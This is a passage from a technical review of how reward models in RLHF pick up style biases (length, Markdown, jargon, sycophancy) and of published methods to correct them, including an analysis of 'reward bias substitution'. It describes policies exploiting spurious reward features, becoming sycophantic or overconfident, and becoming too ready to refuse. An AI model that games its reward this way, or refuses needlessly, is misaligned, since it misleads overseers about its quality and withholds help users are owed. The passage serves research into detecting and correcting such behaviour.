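Developers often discard disagreement before training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used the same filter as for HelpSteer3-Preference, and this filter raised agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. No rater had changed an opinion, and if the discarded votes reflected a minority's taste, the reward model does not learn that taste.

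Majority votes can also exaggerate a preference. If each of three raters independently picks the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, the majority picks it 72.5% of the time. This increases that answer's lead in Bradley-Terry points from 0.64 to 0.97 before any training.

The alternative is to train on the share of votes, q, that answer 1 received:

loss = −q × log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − q) × log σ(r₂ − r₁)

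For a six-to-four split, this loss is smallest when answer 1 leads by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points. With a majority label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Using the share preserves the size of the preference but doesn't distinguish careless votes from real differences of taste.

A model can instead learn a separate score for each group of raters, if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough votes from each. The developer must then decide whose scores count when training a policy. Averaging the scores brings back the compromise that separate scores were meant to avoid. Using the score of the user's own group would respect differences in taste, but on political questions it could reward the policy for telling users what their side wants to hear.

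## Correcting the reward model

A reward model can become biased toward style even when the ratings it learns from are not, so researchers have also tried to correct the model itself. Some change the pairs of texts it trains on, some change its structure or training objective, and others edit the model after training.

### A test that sets style against correctness

Several of these methods were tested on RM-Bench, which has each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). A language model wrote the two versions without Markdown. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups. In the Easy group, the right answer has the more elaborate style; in the Normal group, the styles match; and in the Hard group, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.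 The prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety.

Higher accuracy on the Hard group is limited evidence of better judgment. If a correction removed the effect of style from the reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained, and changed nothing else, the model's accuracy in all three groups would become 70.6%, the figure for Normal. Accuracy would rise by 28 points on Hard, fall by 17 on Easy and rise by almost 4 overall, although the model would be no better at recognizing a right answer.

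A correction can also go too far, so accuracy on Hard means little without the results on Easy and Normal. A model that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard and zero on Easy. A crude comparison method in *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It subtracted the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for Markdown and for plain text whenever the model scored an answer. Accuracy on Hard rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but on Easy it fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, and on Normal from 74.9% to 54.0%, not far above guessing.

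### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected four reward models by fine-tuning them on additional preference pairs, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. They started with pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the new pair ranked the original chosen answer above the rewritten one. For jargon, this meant ranking a plainly worded answer above one full of technical terms. The team used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. For structure and jargon, a quarter of the examples came from Chatbot Arena, to keep the new data close to natural text.

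Average miscalibration, the share of choices that differ from the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The results varied greatly by feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---:|---:|
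| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average drop in miscalibration. Across the other three features, miscalibration rose by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

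The figures for structure and sycophancy suggest a weakness in the method. Every rewritten pair marks the answer with the feature as the worse one, so the pairs can train the model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. That helps when a model favors a feature far more than people do, as with jargon. But the uncorrected models preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so training them against both features moved them away from human choices. A developer who uses this method needs to measure human preferences first.

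The result for length is harder to interpret because the models' preference for padded answers fell from 60.1% to about 45%, closer to the human figure of 33.7%, but miscalibration hardly changed. The raters had agreed about padding no more often than chance, so perhaps no correction could have matched their majority verdicts much better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also pooled 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness. Fine-tuning the reward model once on this pool brought all three preferences closer to people's but lowered its RewardBench score by about 0.9 points. GPT-4o followed similar instructions to add these features to both the training and test examples, so the correction may work less well on jargon or padding from another writer.

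### Training on ties

Ties can weaken a reward model's preference for a style without reversing it. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in style, one of which is randomly labeled the winner. The model can't predict these labels, so any weight it puts on a stylistic feature such as length makes its predictions worse.

The formula for the weight on a spurious feature shows how adding ties changes the earlier example, in which raters slightly favored longer answers. There, 100 pairs gave length a weight of 0.17 and accuracy 1.17. Adding 100 ties that differ in length lowers the weight on length to 0.08 and raises the weight on accuracy slightly, to 1.18. With 900 ties, the weights are 0.02 and 1.20. More ties bring the weight on length closer to zero but never below it.

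Some ties do more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the pressure a tie puts on the gap between its two scores is

½ × tanh(gap / 2)

This is zero if the model already scores both answers equally, 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 points and 0.38 for a gap of 2 points. So the simplest way to choose ties is to score all the available ones with the trained model and keep those with the largest gaps. The team also tried a rule that needs more computation, which estimates how each tie would affect the model's fit to the rest of the training data, but it did not do consistently better.

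The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 5,000 comparisons. One task was again to choose between hotels, where seven irrelevant details tended to accompany the better one. In the other, the right choice was always the safe answer to a risky request, which usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. The test data reversed both patterns. With 500 ties selected by their gaps, accuracy on the reversed pairs was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 random ties. Using all 2,000 available ties gave 95.3% and 75.5%, but this lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on emoji pairs like those in training, since the emojis no longer helped the model guess.

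The starting point of training also matters. When the team added all the ties and continued training a model that had already learned from the ordinary pairs, its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.7% on test pairs where emojis carried no information. But the typical score gap between an answer with emojis and the same answer without them grew from about 4.5 points to 5.0. Retraining from the beginning shrank it to about 0.8. Someone who checked only accuracy would have thought both versions had largely stopped relying on emojis.

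A hotel's street number or an emoji is easy to change without affecting quality, but cutting the padding from an answer about exercise may also cut something useful. Training on a pair that isn't really a tie teaches the model to ignore a real difference. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave natural preference data for future work. RRM, a method from other researchers, takes two answers written for other prompts and treats them as equally bad answers to the current one. This avoids the problem of making ties, and the developer doesn't need to know which feature is spurious. But the two answers usually also differ in substance, so the theory behind tie training doesn't cover them.

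### Reweighting the existing pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet add no text at all. Their method, patterning, keeps the 74,508 Skywork pairs and changes how much each one counts. They first train a reward model in the usual way and then sample many slightly altered copies of it. Suppose the copies with a low loss on one training pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard group of RM-Bench. Giving that pair more weight should then improve performance on Hard. The team measures this with a quantity called the susceptibility:

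susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the group, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If it is negative, more weight on the pair should lower the loss on the group. The team aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, then solved for the smallest weight changes that should achieve this. The resulting weight was negative for 5.3% of the pairs, and the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs before retraining. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after.

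| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety prompts that deserve an answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

The overall gain on Hard is 14.2 points, half of what removing style completely would bring. In chat, the more elaborate style no longer helps or hurts an answer on average, but nothing changed in code.

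The last row of the table shows a serious side effect. In those comparisons, the wrong answer is a needless refusal, and refusals tend to be short. Patterning had given an average weight of only 0.27 to the 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer beat a refusal. When the researchers reset those weights to 1, about two thirds of the damage on Easy disappeared and the gain on Hard remained. The longer answers in these pairs really were better, so correcting for length had also weakened the model's training to prefer helpful answers to needless refusals.

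A more detailed target, with separate goals for five kinds of prompts, avoided most of this damage. It raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points, but accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. RewardBench 2 is the better check because RM-Bench was both the target and the test, although the team had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each new target requires another full training run. The weights can be reused on other models to some extent. Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 improved Hard scores by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version and 13.6 on the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

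### Separating quality from style inside the model

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024), an early example of changing the reward model's structure, gives the model separate outputs for length and quality. A developer can then train a policy on the quality score alone, but must know in advance that length is the problem.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the unwanted feature. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of a text into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part, which does not. Training pursues four goals together:

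- The causal part should predict the raters' choices.
- The causal part should hold as little information as possible.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
- A small extra predictor, called an adversary, tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and the split should make it fail.

On test pairs from the same dialogue dataset, CausalRM picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time, against 70.6% for a standard reward model. On four other dialogue datasets, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. In mathematics, its average score hardly varied with solution length, whereas the models it was compared with tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

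To test for sycophancy, the team planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, the phrase appeared equally often in both. The standard model's accuracy on the original dialogue dataset fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. But the phrase is hardly sycophantic, because it doesn't agree with anything the user believes. A real preference for flattery would also vary more than a fixed opening and would probably be harder to remove.

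It isn't obvious why these goals should remove a bias that the raters themselves have. If raters favor long answers, length helps to predict their choices. The adversary then removes information about length from the non-causal part, but the causal part keeps it, alongside accuracy, because it has to predict those choices. Preference data can't show whether raters favor long answers because they are better or because the raters are biased, and splitting the representation doesn't add that information. The improvement may come from the limit on information, which would lead the model to drop its weaker predictors.

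### Recovering the question from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses information from outside the ratings. Its method, CARP, assumes that a relevant answer reveals what the prompt was, while padding and flattery could accompany almost any prompt. A separate model, the decoder, reconstructs a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. Its error, s, should be low when the answer sticks to the prompt. The decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, because whatever the four have in common probably comes from the prompt and not from one writer's habits.

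In tests, the error was lower for an original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Between the chosen and rejected answers of ordinary preference pairs, it did no better than guessing. The error is therefore of little use for finding the better answer, but it can help to discourage padding. Lu and colleagues add it to the usual loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

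If the reward model fit this loss perfectly, its new score would equal the old score minus k × s. In effect, the method deducts points for text that has little to do with the prompt.

| Overall accuracy on RewardBench | Standard | RRM | CARP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 72.46% | 75.51% | 74.54% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

CARP did better than RRM on the larger model and worse on the smaller one, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor either. Most of CARP's gain on the larger model came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 7 points. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on chat and 1.5 points on safety.

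RewardBench doesn't isolate style, so the team also tested on rewritten answers. When the larger model compared a lengthened answer with a shortened version of it, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 48.0% after correction, where 50% would mean indifference to length. When it compared two lengthened answers, one of which drifted off topic, it chose the one on topic 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

CARP can penalize a proper refusal of a dangerous request, because refusing departs from what the user asked for. Lu and colleagues limit this by switching the extra term off in extreme cases, which make up about 7% of the training pairs. They also warn that an on-topic answer can be false. The decoder took less than an hour to train on one graphics card, and the larger reward model took about ten hours on eight H200 chips. Both required far less computation than patterning.

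### Switching off style features

Sun and colleagues change a finished reward model without retraining it. The model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated properties, which is why the crude subtraction did so much damage. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the activations from them. Many of the features correspond to something recognizable. For example, the team found one that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

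GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and then removed the markup without changing the words. For each feature, the researchers measured how much more active it was in the Markdown version and how much this difference varied across answers. They selected the ten features with the best combination of a large difference and little variation, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a text. Most of these were in the model's first few layers, which process the surface of a text.

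Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The small change on Normal suggests that the method had little effect on how the models judge substance. But accuracy on Hard still averaged only 53.5%, about 20 points below Normal. In two of the three kinds of Hard comparison, the answers differ in length, a difference that features for Markdown symbols probably don't capture.

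Features found in one model don't always suit another. Applying Skywork's features to a reward model from the Tulu 3 project raised its accuracy on Hard from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its accuracy on Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. In a separate test of politeness, adding polite phrases to the rejected answers reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing features linked to politeness restored it to 66.0%. The method also requires an already trained sparse autoencoder for the base model.

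Removing a preference for formatting doesn't necessarily bring a reward model closer to human preferences, since the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also liked structured answers. Setting the features to zero removes the preference everywhere, even where numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow.

### Biases within reach of a linear correction

*One Bias After Another* proposes a related method called mechanistic reward shaping. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe it, the work found persistent biases in five reward models, relating to length, uncertainty, the position of the answer, sycophancy and the styles of particular language models. For each bias, a linear probe looks for a direction v in the activations h along which texts with and without the feature differ. If v has length 1, the correction is

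corrected h = h − (h · v) × v

where h · v measures how far the activations point in that direction. Afterwards, the corrected activations contain nothing along v, and a score computed from them can't depend on it.

The method removes biases that a single direction can represent, but is less effective against others. It could correct a fixed penalty for every hedge. Correcting a reward model that doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified doubt would be harder, because removing the direction for hedges would stop all hedges from affecting the score, including those that warn the reader of a likely mistake. The tests used pairs designed to show each bias, not RM-Bench, so the results are hard to compare with SteerRM's. Other methods adjust the reward model's scores for length without changing the model.

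The table lists the features on which researchers tested each method.

| Method | What it changes | Features tested | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Adds pairs in which the feature loses | Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness | Up to 1,000 examples per feature |
| Selective Tie Learning (Moya, Matlia and colleagues) | Adds ties | Irrelevant hotel details, emojis | Edits that leave quality unchanged |
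| Patterning (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) | Reweights pairs | Length, Markdown | About 2,000 GPU-hours, plus retraining |
| ODIN | Separates two outputs | Length | A feature known in advance |
| CausalRM (Yang, Yang and colleagues) | Splits the representation | Length, one planted phrase | Training with extra components |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | Adds a term to the loss | Length, sycophancy, drifting off topic | A decoder, plus retraining |
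| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | Sets features to zero | Markdown, politeness | An existing sparse autoencoder |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Removes a direction | Length, uncertainty, position, sycophancy, model-specific style | A linear probe for each bias |

### Dialect and political slant

None of these tests concerned dialect or political slant. The sycophancy tests come closest, but a reward model can favor flattery without favoring either political side.

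Training on ties seems the most natural way to correct for dialect. A developer could pair a reply in African American English (AAE) with a standard English reply that has the same content, and choose at random which one to label as preferred. The AAE would need to read like something a speaker would write, because replies produced by fixed rules would mostly teach the reward model to tolerate strange spellings. The two replies are equally good only for a user who doesn't mind which dialect the model uses. Most of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed favored standard English for email, so two versions of an email would not be a tie for them.

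Two texts with opposing politics can be treated as a tie when they disagree about values, as equally careful arguments for and against the death penalty do. A true and a false statement about climate change should not be treated as a tie, even if each pleases one party. The overlap between politics and accuracy also limits methods that edit activations. In Fulay and colleagues' study, the reward models trained on preferences leaned strongly left on climate change, but a probe trained to separate the two sides would pick up differences in accuracy as well as politics. Removing the probe's direction could make the reward model worse at recognizing false claims about the climate.

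## Whether removing one bias shifts pressure to another

Most corrections target one feature. Developers usually check them on audit data, a fixed set of answers that the reward model scores before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can pass this check and still lead a policy to exploit a different feature. They call this reward bias substitution.

They start by observing that style features tend to occur together and that each carries some information about quality. For example, language models can lengthen an answer by adding qualifications when they are unsure, so longer answers may also hedge more. Reward models often respond to several such features at once, as the five tested in *One Bias After Another* did. A policy that is no longer rewarded for length can therefore still raise its score through other features.

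Developers can use audit data to confirm that a correction has stopped length from affecting the score. But the policy then writes new answers, in which length, confidence and accuracy may be related differently, and developers who check only the audit data will not see which features have changed.

Links between features can be hard to establish. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to have behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the team instead grouped responses by the model's separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster, the difference was 15 characters and could have been due to chance. They also cite a study in which training a policy to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy increased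 both, which suggests a link in the opposite direction.

### The calculation with two features

The formula for growth in length, w × s² / β, extends to confidence as a second feature, with β again the penalty on drift. The shifts become

length: (w_L × s_L² + w_C × covariance) / β

confidence: (w_C × s_C² + w_L × covariance) / β

Here w_L and w_C are the rewards for length and confidence, and the covariance is negative if longer answers hedge more. If we measure both features in standard deviations, each s is 1 and the covariance equals the correlation. Suppose the correlation is −0.5, the reward for confidence is 0.1 and β is 0.1.

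| Reward for length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −0.2 | −2.5 | +2.0 |

When the reward for length is 0.2, it lowers confidence by one standard deviation because longer answers hedge more, and the reward for confidence cancels this by raising it the same amount. Removing the reward for length therefore raises confidence, and penalizing length raises it further. The reward for confidence stays at 0.1 throughout, so an auditor who measured that reward would find no change.

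Dropping the reward for length changes the average of any other feature by −w_L × (the feature's covariance with length) / β. If length has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy, dropping the 0.2-point reward lowers average accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation is negative, accuracy improves.

The reward for confidence does not appear in this formula, so even if it were zero, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by one standard deviation, back to the starting model's level. Lamparth and colleagues would count this as a change in another feature, because they compare the corrected policy with the uncorrected one. But the correction has only undone a side effect of the length bias, without shifting any pressure to confidence. Comparing both policies with the starting model would distinguish this side effect from a real shift in pressure.

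### A length penalty in training

To test the idea, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model from Skywork's second series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored the answers, and the team subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = r(answer) − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 8, a response lost 4 points for an extra 50 tokens. For each of three values of λ, the team did four training runs of 600 steps, each with a different random seed. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where a model answers trivia questions in its own words and states how likely its answer is to be right, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

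| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers that became wrong after the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

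The strongest penalty made answers shorter, raised stated confidence and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. Since MMLU accuracy held steady, the policy probably had not lost knowledge in general. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the changes. Sycophancy did not change reliably. Hosking and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences may itself make models more assertive. This experiment did not reproduce that effect, but the runs were short and measured confidence as a stated percentage, which is different from an assertive tone.

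It is less clear that the pressure moved to confidence. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The rise in stated confidence from 80% to 84% can't explain why more answers were wrong, so something else must have changed too. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the policy's score came to depend more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions.

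The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8. Each run covered 1,000 questions, so most of that width must come from differences between the four runs. One or two bad runs could account for much of the drop. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

The penalty also subtracted the same amount per token for every prompt, regardless of how much length raised the reward model's score on that prompt. There was little length bias to correct, because training cut answers off at 256 tokens and the average length grew only from 192 to 204 tokens without a penalty. With λ at 8, answers ended up shorter than the starting model's. The experiment therefore resembles the −0.2 case in the calculation, where the developer penalizes length, more than the case where the developer only stops rewarding it.

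An earlier study of three larger models, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found a different side effect from a similar penalty. The win rate declined late in training and the policies became too ready to refuse, which is almost the opposite of overconfidence. The study did not compare their refusals with those of an unpenalized policy. If both results hold up, developers can't easily predict which feature will change. An audit of the Skywork reward model used in the new experiment found ten candidates among the 17 attributes tested. These ten, which included invented quotations and triple spaces between words, raised the score although a strong AI judge disfavored them.

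### Calibrating finished scores

Post-hoc calibration corrects a reward model's scores without retraining it. The method fits a smooth curve f to the relation between score and length across many answers, then subtracts the curve:

corrected score = r(answer) − f(length)

Calibration assumes that true quality does not depend on length. In the original results, according to Lamparth and colleagues, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained on calibrated scores had higher length-controlled win rates.

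In their re-test, Lamparth and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write 64 answers to each prompt and had five reward models pick the best, with and without calibration. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the answers to all prompts were pooled. But the correlations often grew among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers a reward model chooses between.

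| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Win rate of calibrated choices, AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| RewardBench 2 team's Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
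| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can explain this. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.1 points among answers to the same prompt, but prompts that call for long answers also have higher scores overall, so the pooled increase is 0.5 points per 100 words. Subtracting that amount leaves a penalty of 0.4 points per 100 words within each prompt. On GSM8K, hard problems may get longer solutions and lower scores, in which case calibration would add a bonus for length instead.

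Mechanistic reward shaping, the linear correction from *One Bias After Another*, avoids this problem by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. It moved all five within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval towards zero. For four of the five reward models, the answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it. The exception, with a win rate of 46.2%, was the RewardBench 2 team's model, which had not favored long answers before the correction. Three people co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

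Calibration did little harm. The win rates are all close to 50%, and average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because accuracy with one reward model dropped by 3.6 points. The team tested only one calibration strength, although users can tune it. The re-test supports the claim that success on audit data may not carry over to the answers a model selects. It doesn't show that one bias replaced another, because the remaining bias was still about length and the team did not measure other features.

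### The two theorems

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from audit data alone can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the data. In their proof, the same correction succeeds with one starting model and does harm with another. The reward model and audit data are the same in both cases, so every audit score is too.

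In the proof, a reward model gives one point per unit of each of three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy affects true quality, and the correction removes the reward for length. When β is 1, each of the other two features then falls by its correlation with length in the starting model's answers, or rises if that correlation is negative.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
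|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another feature changes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the substitution case because the definition counts a change in either direction.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit scores can still be useful predictors. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models and optimized policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the results at 0.75 when the reward models picked the best of several answers, and at 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

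The proof also assumes that the audit data do not come from the starting model. If they do, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by exp(r / β) and estimate what the ideal policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable if that policy favors answers the starting model rarely produces.

By the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome from the average true quality and the average of each spurious feature, measured both for a policy trained with the correction and for one trained without it. This follows almost directly, since the outcomes are defined by these averages. Developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but they rarely know true quality and can never be sure that their list of spurious features is complete.

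### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases, including ODIN, RRM, patterning and mechanistic reward shaping. None reported enough evidence to certify success:

- Five had a setting in which quality fell. For two of them, post-hoc calibration and mechanistic reward shaping, that evidence came from the re-test.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features.
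- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

No work measured confidence in the answers of a trained policy, although a length correction could easily affect it.

One of the failures came from balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model, and they won 25% of comparisons and lost 45% with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers did not measure other features, so either overcorrection or substitution could explain this result.

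Some newer methods address several biases together. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticizes earlier corrections for targeting a single type of bias or modeling only simple linear correlations, and proposes a method for more complex and varied biases. Lamparth and colleagues treat the method's outcome as undetermined because the paper's evidence does not separate a reduction in bias from a general improvement. A broader correction leaves a policy fewer features to exploit, but the policy can still exploit those the correction does not cover.

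However, the missing evidence does not demonstrate failure. Most of these researchers could not have known the standard, and 25 of the 30 works contain no result in which quality clearly fell. The survey shows that substitution has gone largely unmeasured, but it does not establish that substitution is common.

### Tests of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to do the following:

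- Train policies with the corrected and uncorrected reward models, or have each reward model pick the best of many answers, and compare the results.
- Measure features that the correction does not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and judge quality independently of the reward model.
- Report the spread of scores before and after the correction, because a bias may shrink only because smaller scores have made training weaker.
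- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Try weaker versions of a correction that fails to improve quality. If a weaker version does improve it, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed useful information.
- Fit the correction to audit data from different kinds of raters, such as people and AI judges, and check whether the outcome changes.

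Passing these tests would show that pressure had not moved to any of the measured features. The first test need not be expensive, since the team ran all its own experiments through an API or on a single graphics card. However, results for small models may not apply to large ones.

### Dialect and ideology

None of these experiments measured dialect or political slant, but a correction for another feature could plausibly affect both. Giving each side's case usually takes more words than arguing for one side, so a length penalty might make political answers more one-sided. A correction that discourages casual wording might also discourage AAE if the reward model does not distinguish dialect from register.

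A correction for political slant could make answers vaguer, increase refusals or encourage the policy to agree with whoever is asking. Average slant can hide this agreement. If answers lean one point left for progressives and one point right for an equal number of conservatives, the average is zero. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their classification can miss changes that leave an average unchanged. A test for ideology should therefore measure slant separately for users who state different political identities and for users who state none. It should also check accuracy on questions that the evidence has settled, because correcting for slant can make those answers less accurate.

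Dialect has a similar problem. A model could use AAE in the right share of its replies overall but use it in work emails and avoid it in casual chats, the reverse of what many of the Black Americans surveyed by Sandoval and colleagues wanted. A test for this would need to use the same questions in both dialects, in formal and casual settings, and record the accuracy, length and hedging of the replies as well as their dialect.

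The choice of raters would matter even more than it does for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of a rule that prefers neutral answers to informative ones. Where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of people's choices in PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena. A correction for slant fitted to one of these datasets could therefore push answers away from what raters in the other prefer. An answer key can settle whether quality rose or fell on trivia questions, but there is none for disputes over values or the choice of dialect, so developers would have to report quality separately for each group, such as Democrats and Republicans, or AAE speakers and other users. A single average could rise even if the correction made answers worse for one group.
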